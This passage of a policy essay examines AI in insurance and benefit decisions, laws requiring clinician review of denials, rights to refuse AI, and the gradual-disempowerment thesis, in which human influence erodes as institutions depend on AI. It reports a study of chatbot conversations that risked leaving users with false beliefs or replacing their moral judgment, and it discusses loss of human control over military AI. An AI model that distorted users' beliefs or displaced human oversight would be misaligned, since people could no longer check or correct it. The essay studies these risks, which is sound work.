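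Appeals are much more common in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American public health plan for older people. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests for approval before treatment. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

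| Out of every 1,000 denials | Appealed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims, 2021 | Fewer than 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2023 | 117 | 96 |

Help from doctors may account for much of the gap. Doctors have a reason to help a patient who is waiting for treatment, but a patient billed after treatment may face the insurer alone.

The Medicare Advantage figures show that a second look often changes the result, and that nearly nine in ten people whose requests were denied never got one. The success rate of four in five for appeals doesn't measure how many denials were wrong, because people probably appeal their strongest cases, and some win because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. The figures also don't separate decisions by software from decisions by people.

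AI may lead more people to appeal, which would make reviewers harder to ignore but also busier. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes tools, some of them free, that draft appeals from a patient's records and plan documents. The right to a human reviewer might then depend partly on customers using AI to request one.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

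In 2025 four American states passed laws against using AI to deny care as medically unnecessary or to deny approval in advance, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). These laws apply even if the patient doesn't ask for human review. Arizona, for example, requires a health care provider to review the case independently before the insurer denies it.

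RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists new 2026 laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington, which brought the total to more than a dozen states. The Washington and Iowa laws already apply. The Colorado, Georgia and Utah laws start in January 2027, and the Illinois law starts in January 2028.

Washington's law includes several of the safeguards against review that is only a formality. A licensed professional must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The insurer must tell the patient the reviewer's credentials and report to the state what share of its denials it made with AI's help. That share doesn't show how often reviewers disagreed with the AI, so it would be more useful to report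 how many AI-recommended denials they reversed.

Utah's law requires the reviewer to exercise independent medical judgment and forbids relying solely on someone else's recommendation, including an AI's. The law will be hard to enforce unless an inspector can see what the reviewer read and for how long.

These state laws leave out many people. KFF explains that most Americans with insurance through an employer are in plans the employer funds itself, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules. The state laws also mostly concern whether care is medically necessary, so an insurer may not need a clinician to reject a claim for a treatment the policy excludes. Congress could weaken the laws further by adopting the Trump administration's proposal to override state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome.

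### A duty on the firm compared with an opt-out

Mandatory review deals with the fixed-cost problem, because the insurer can't let its review department shrink when customers stop asking for reviews. Suppose an insurer receives a million requests a year and its software recommends denying 80,000. If a clinician must read each recommended denial at a cost of $40, the insurer spends $3.2 million, or $3.20 per request. If patients have to ask for a review, and only 0.2% of those denied do, the insurer reviews 160 cases. If the department costs $1,000,000, each review then costs $6,250.

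The duty also makes careless denials less profitable. An insurer that has to spend $40 on a review saves nothing by denying a $30 blood test. Under a right of appeal, the insurer can deny the test at almost no cost and rely on most patients to give up. Other customers pay slightly more when the insurer approves tests it should have refused, but they get the same protection.

An advantage of appeals is that the reviewer has more time. A doctor with two appeals a day can read the whole file and ring the patient's own doctor, unlike one who has 200 denials to approve in a day. A sensible law might combine a brief review of every denial with a thorough one for anyone who appeals.

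The state laws don't help a person who wants to keep her file away from software, because AI may still read her records and recommend an answer, and it may usually approve her request by itself. An opt-out would prevent this, if she knew about it and used it in time. Colorado's general right to human review and California's human appeal exception, both described earlier, also let software make the first decision.

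A regulator could apply the clinicians' rule to car insurance without giving anyone an opt-out, for instance by requiring an underwriter to check every price increase above 20%. A driver whose premium doubled because of an error in his file would then get a human review without asking, though the driver with a clean record and an ordinary quote would not.

### Getting a person on the phone

A customer may need to reach a person before she can ask for a review. Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, describes how hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account of $125. The company's chatbot offered to connect her to a human. She accepted four times, and each time it repeated the offer.

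Elliott points out that American laws on human review cover only decisions that lawmakers consider important, such as credit, housing and health care. In 2024 the White House announced that a federal agency would start writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the agency never proposed the rule.

Since June 2026, an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance has entitled consumers to human help before they sign a contract if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. The directive covers insurance, but the person only has to explain the contract, not set the price. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that will require large companies to give callers access to a person and answer most calls within three minutes. Without a time limit, a company could comply by employing one person and leaving callers to wait for hours.

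### What Americans say they want

Americans say they want people involved in these decisions. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 46% wanted AI to have no part in health insurance claim decisions, and only 5% were open to AI making them without human review (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). Far more, 78%, would let AI translate for patients, though most of them wanted a human to check the translation.

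Americans "generally don't want AI operating solo," Eileen Yam told Bloomberg in an interview in Insurance Journal's *Americans Reject Use of AI for Medical and Coverage Decisions* (2026). Pew also found that 53% of adults feel they have little or no control over the use of AI in their health care (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*).

People can answer a survey without having to pay, wait or fill in a form, so these figures can't predict how many would refuse AI if refusing required any of those things. Few people appeal denied claims and hardly anyone refuses a smart meter, but those choices differ from refusing AI and are made by different people. Many patients have no denial to appeal, and someone who doesn't know that software processed her claim has no reason to ask for a human reviewer.

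People may also care about having a human alternative even if few use it. Yam and colleagues found that people on lower incomes were less open to AI in all eight healthcare tasks studied. They would also find it hardest to pay a $75 fee or spend an afternoon on the phone. A rule that binds the firm gives them a human decision without the fee or the call.

### What would settle the disagreement

Regulators could test reviewers by planting errors. They might choose ten insurers, add 40 files with known mistakes to each one's ordinary work, and count how many the reviewers catch. Half the insurers would give reviewers a minimum time per file, the original documents and full authority to overturn the model, while the other half carried on as usual. If reviewers in the first group caught 150 of their 200 planted files and those in the second caught 20, the design of the review would clearly matter.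 If both groups caught about 20, these changes would not have been enough to make review worthwhile.

To find out whether human review lasts, a regulator would have to follow the same insurers for several years and record how many customers ask for a person, what each request costs and how long the customer waits. It would also have to repeat the test with planted errors each year. If the number of requests halved while waiting times and the share of errors caught stayed the same, the pessimists would be wrong that human review gets worse as fewer customers use it. If reviewers caught fewer errors every year even where the law guaranteed them time and authority, keeping human review available would not be enough to keep it useful.

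## Whether individual refusal can slow gradual disempowerment

Even if the driver's right worked perfectly, so that refusing AI pricing cost her nothing and the underwriter who read her file caught the model's mistakes, her insurer, its bank and its government regulator may still need fewer people every year. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people, could therefore continue. Some people think rights like hers would slow it. Others think only rules that bind whole industries could, and some doubt it will happen at all.

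### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and laws, but also because they need people's labour, spending and consent. A company that treats its staff badly loses them to rivals. A government whose citizens are ill or badly educated collects less tax and has fewer capable soldiers.

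AI could make companies and governments much less dependent on people. If software does the work, a company has less reason to care whether its staff leave, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies loses less when its citizens are poor or angry. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a rough precedent, since many of their governments need little tax from their citizens and are not very accountable to them. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil.

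Competition is enough to cause gradual disempowerment, even if no AI plots against anyone. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, describes a company board that overrules its AI, after which the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The first firms to hand over decisions to AI mostly do well, which encourages the rest.

Losses of human influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Companies that employ few people can still lobby for looser rules, and AI-made media can get voters used to the result. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that people keep expecting one of these areas to fix the problems in another. If wages disappear, they expect the state to redistribute income. If the state stops needing taxpayers, they expect democratic culture to restrain it, and if AI takes over culture,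 they turn back to the economy or the government. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but all three areas would rely less on people at the same time.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively and strengthening democratic processes. They also want AI delegates that can represent people's interests and still compete. They regard most of their proposals as stopgaps and call for research on how to keep whole societies, not just individual AI systems, in line with human interests. They don't propose a legal right to refuse AI. The closest they come is a passing remark that people may have no viable way to opt out of parts of culture.

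### What researchers have measured

The gradual disempowerment thesis is an argument about the future, and nobody has measured the process as a whole. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version presented at a leading machine learning conference, is a position paper, which argues for a view. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem could be very important but is very uncertain how likely it is.

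The best data so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Douglas and Duvenaud also worked on the disempowerment paper. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

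Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations on which users had sent feedback, so a change in who sends feedback could explain it. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. If people enjoy the exchanges that most threaten their independence, a right to refuse them won't do much good.

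Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Their data also can't show whether companies and governments have become less responsive to people, which is the central claim of the gradual disempowerment thesis.

### Whether people would really lose control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but expects people to keep their influence through what they own. Shareholders would still receive the profits, and AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems earned income of their own, governments could tax more than half of it.

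Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so Davidson expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times more likely than everyone losing control of AI that does what its developers intend. Concentrated power and a universal loss of control may feel much the same to a driver who owns no shares.

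Duvenaud doubts that ownership is so secure. In an interview with Wiblin, he points to English aristocrats who owned land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also mentions kings who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. The kings are a weaker example of a gradual process, since Parliament beheaded one and drove out another. But shares have value only while a state enforces the owner's claim to them, so Davidson's answer relies heavily on the state.

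Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is more competent and less selfish than people. Kulveit expects the most capable systems to serve the companies and governments that will build them. The driver already has this problem on a small scale, because the model that sets her premium may do exactly what her insurer wants.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the gradual disempowerment thesis portrays people as too passive. He argues that it includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over AI. The workers at risk today are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects Europe, China and the United States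 to diverge, because their institutions differ.

His examples show that people resist, but not that their resistance succeeds. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend the industry. By his account, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolt. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* is more pessimistic than either, questioning whether today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves. If they don't, dependence on AI could take hold faster.

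### What refusal could preserve

People can depend on AI without being powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Even a few people who refuse AI might matter by preserving a way to regain that influence.

If 1% of an insurer's two million customers ask for a human decision and each underwriter reads 2,000 files a year, the insurer needs ten underwriters. Ten people couldn't price two million policies, but they could train others if the model failed. Losing some skills does little harm, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who forget how to navigate by the stars but have GPS. Losing the ability to tell when a price is wrong would do more harm, because nobody could then check the model.

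Human decisions also give regulators something to compare the model with. But people who refuse AI are an unrepresentative sample. A regulator could get a better comparison by sending randomly chosen files to underwriters, which wouldn't require anyone to refuse. If the model turned down 12% of applicants and underwriters turned down 8%, about 1,000 files decided by each would be enough to show that the gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

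Regulators can also treat refusals as a warning. If the share of customers asking for a human jumped from 1% to 5% after a software update, a regulator would have good reason to investigate the update. But once the customers who object most to the model have opted out, they have less reason to complain about its mistakes, which still affect everyone else.

The claim that individual refusal will slow the spread of AI is harder to defend. Suppose an AI pricing system costs $5 million a year and saves $40 of staff time per file. It pays for itself at 125,000 files a year. An insurer with two million customers, each with one file a year, would therefore keep using it until about 94% of them refused. A few refusals would preserve a small human service, but they would hardly affect how fast the insurer automated everything else.

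### Why too few people refuse

A person who refuses AI pays the whole cost of refusing but shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and charges $100 extra for refusing. Each refusal helps keep human underwriters in the market, which is worth, say, 20 cents to every customer, including the one who refuses. Her refusal costs her $100 and produces $200 of benefit, but she receives only 20 cents of it.

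| | Nobody else refuses | 500 others refuse | All 999 others refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her gain if she accepts AI | $0 | $100.00 | $199.80 |
| Her gain if she refuses | −$99.80 | $0.20 | $100.00 |

She is $99.80 better off accepting AI whatever the others do, and so is everyone else. If they all follow their own interest, nobody refuses and nobody gains anything, even though each would gain $100 if they all refused.

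Some customers would still refuse, because they would pay more than $99.80 to have a person decide. More would refuse if the surcharge were lower, so limits on the price of refusal help here too. But even free refusal may not be enough. When Vermont let people refuse smart meters for free, 97% took the meter. Unraveling makes the problem worse, because the surcharge rises as careful drivers accept AI.

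Refusal is more likely to work if the benefit depends on a minimum number of people refusing. For example, the human service might survive only if 300 customers use it, and its survival might be worth $200 to each person. The 300th customer then gets $200 for her $100. The insurer could collect pledges that take effect only once 300 people have signed, so that no one pays for a service that closes anyway. Each customer would still prefer that 300 others signed, because she would then benefit without paying.

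The 20-cent figure is invented, and nobody has measured what one person's refusal is worth to other people. Leaving the decision to each customer is fine if a refusal is worth nothing to others, but will produce far too few refusals if it is worth a lot.

### Decisions that no customer can refuse

An insurer can use AI to choose which towns to sell in, which lawsuits to settle and where to invest its premiums. When it buys cover from a reinsurer, software may negotiate for both companies. These choices could affect the driver more than a $100 surcharge does, but a right like Article 22 of the GDPR does not let her refuse them, because they are not decisions about her.

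A citizen also cannot opt out of the software her army uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could lose human control in steps too subtle to notice until people have already given up their authority. It recommends long-term studies to detect this loss early, and research on how best to use the abilities in which people still outperform AI.

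Even when a person has a right to refuse, she may have to give it up. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, calls many such choices false. Someone can turn off location tracking in one app while a rideshare app still records where she is, and giving up her smartphone could cut her off from her community. Similarly, a landlord could put a consent box for AI screening on the application form, and a tenant who has to move by Friday will tick it.

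A law could make the right impossible to waive, just as workers can't legally agree to less than the minimum wage. The landlord would then have to keep a human process available even if a form waived the right, which would make the right close to a duty on the landlord.

### Rules that bind every firm

A duty on firms to keep human underwriters solves the problem in the example with 1,000 customers. No customer gains by refusing alone, but if they all voted for a rule that made everyone pay $100 to keep the underwriters, each would be $100 better off. The rule also protects insurers that want to keep their underwriters, because their rivals have to pay for underwriters too.

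Foreign competition can still weaken the rule. A car insurer generally needs a licence wherever it sells, so a foreign rival can't easily avoid the duty. A software company has no such protection from competitors in countries without the duty. Firms can also press lawmakers to relax the rules. Colorado replaced its broad AI act before the original took effect, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, but neither case proves that competition was the reason.

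Better AI also makes human oversight harder to sustain. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that motivating people to check AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable. If a careful check takes $5 of effort and one file in 100 contains an error, a bonus of $500 per error found makes checking worthwhile. At one error in 10,000 files, the bonus has to be $50,000.

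Lawmakers could instead require important institutions to remain able to work without AI. A benefits office might switch off its AI for one week a year and show that its staff can still decide urgent claims. This would test whether the office can take back control, which an employee's signature on each file does not.

A benefits office has no competitors, but it does have a budget, and it can easily save money by cutting a week of slow human work. An army that insists on slower human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, so a country is unlikely to keep such a rule for long unless its rivals accept the same limits and can verify them.

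### Bargaining as a group

A union can stop its members from undercutting one another, which individual refusal can't do. The contract that ended the American screenwriters' strike in 2023 bars studios from requiring writers to use AI software, but lets writers use it if the studio agrees. This gives each writer a right of refusal that she would have struggled to negotiate alone.

The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, unions lose that leverage as AI replaces their members' work. This favours bargaining early, for terms that will still hold when the union is weaker. Californian rideshare drivers, who according to Kane have begun to organise against self-driving cars, may have little time left to win such terms.

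A data trust would bargain similarly over its members' data, but it would share the weakness that Acemoglu and colleagues found in individual privacy choices. If 30% of drivers joined a trust, insurers could still learn a great deal about them from data on the other 70%. The trust would need to sign up most drivers, or members whom insurers couldn't predict from other people's records.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use a formal model to ask whether bargaining can stop firms from automating more than is good for them. In the model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less, which hurts every firm in the market.

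In an example that uses some of the paper's illustrative values, seven equal firms pay $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. Each task a firm automates saves it $70 but costs the seven firms $35 in lost sales, $5 of which is its own loss. Fitting AI into the business gets harder as a firm automates more, so the cost of adding the next task rises steadily from $0 for the first to $100 for the last. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, stopping when the next one would cost $65 to add. All seven would make more profit if they stopped at 35%. The paper's formulas can also be used to calculate the results of several remedies.

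| Arrangement | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 65% |
| Severance pay of $20 per automated task | 46% |
| Four of the seven firms agree on a limit | 50% at those four, 65% at the others |
| All seven firms keep to a limit | 35% |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | 35% |

Severance pay helps, but workers can bargain only with their own employer, so their bargaining doesn't cover the sales that other firms lose. An agreement among all seven firms to limit automation would work if it lasted. But each firm could raise its profit by breaking the agreement, and its rivals can't easily see how much it has automated. The agreement might also violate competition law.

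The firms in the model foresee all this and automate anyway. This partly answers Davidson, who thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Understanding the problem is not enough if no firm gains by acting alone.

The model is theoretical and concerns wages and profits, not influence. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, its result reverses and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because displaced workers have suffered large and lasting income losses in the past.

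### Taxing automation and sharing the money

The $30 tax works because it charges each firm for the sales that the other six lose to its automation. A proportional tax on profits would not change how much the firms automate, because the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. A universal basic income would not change it either, although it would help people who lost their jobs.

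A tax on AI pricing would also narrow the driver's surcharge. If her insurer owed $30 for each policy that software priced, her neighbour's premium would rise by $37.50. The $50 she pays for an underwriter's time would then put her premium only $12.50 above his. However, she would pay no less than before, and her neighbour might reasonably object to paying more when he had done nothing wrong.

Countries compete for AI companies, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI is harder to tax than physical machines because it is intangible and mobile. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests two common objections to an AI tax, that it shrinks its own base and that it sends business abroad. In the simulation, higher rates did erode the revenue. The risk of losing business abroad depended on what the government taxed. It was serious if the United States taxed providers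 for each token (a small chunk of text that a model processes), but not if a country that imports AI, such as Britain, taxed the value recognised there.

A little evidence from practice comes from South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, which worked through a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites an evaluation suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. The evaluation covered industrial automation and employment, so it can't show whether a tax on AI would help people keep their influence over institutions.

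Government transfers protect people's incomes better than their influence. A worker can strike, but someone who lives on transfers has no work to withhold and must rely on her vote. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that redistribution shifts the burden of protecting people onto the state. If the state also comes to need its citizens less, the payments depend on its goodwill.

### How to tell whether refusal makes a difference

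Researchers could test the thesis's central claim by comparing towns where AI replaces many workers with similar towns where it replaces few. They would need to track for many years how well public services work and how often local policy changes when residents object. If officials became less responsive only in the first group, that would be institutional evidence for the thesis. If the two groups stayed alike even as local governments came to rely much less on residents' work and taxes, that would count strongly against it.

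A second comparison could separate the effect of individual refusal from that of collective rules. Some states might give customers a free right to refuse AI decisions, some might require insurers to keep enough staff to work without AI, and some might do neither. Every insurer would switch off its AI for one week a year. Suppose that after five years insurers could still decide 60% of their usual files in the states with the staffing rule, but only 5% in the other two groups. Individual refusal would then have preserved almost none of insurers' ability to work without AI. If insurers in the states with the right to refuse could instead decide 40%, the small number of customers who refused would have preserved far more of that ability for everyone else than the theory predicts.
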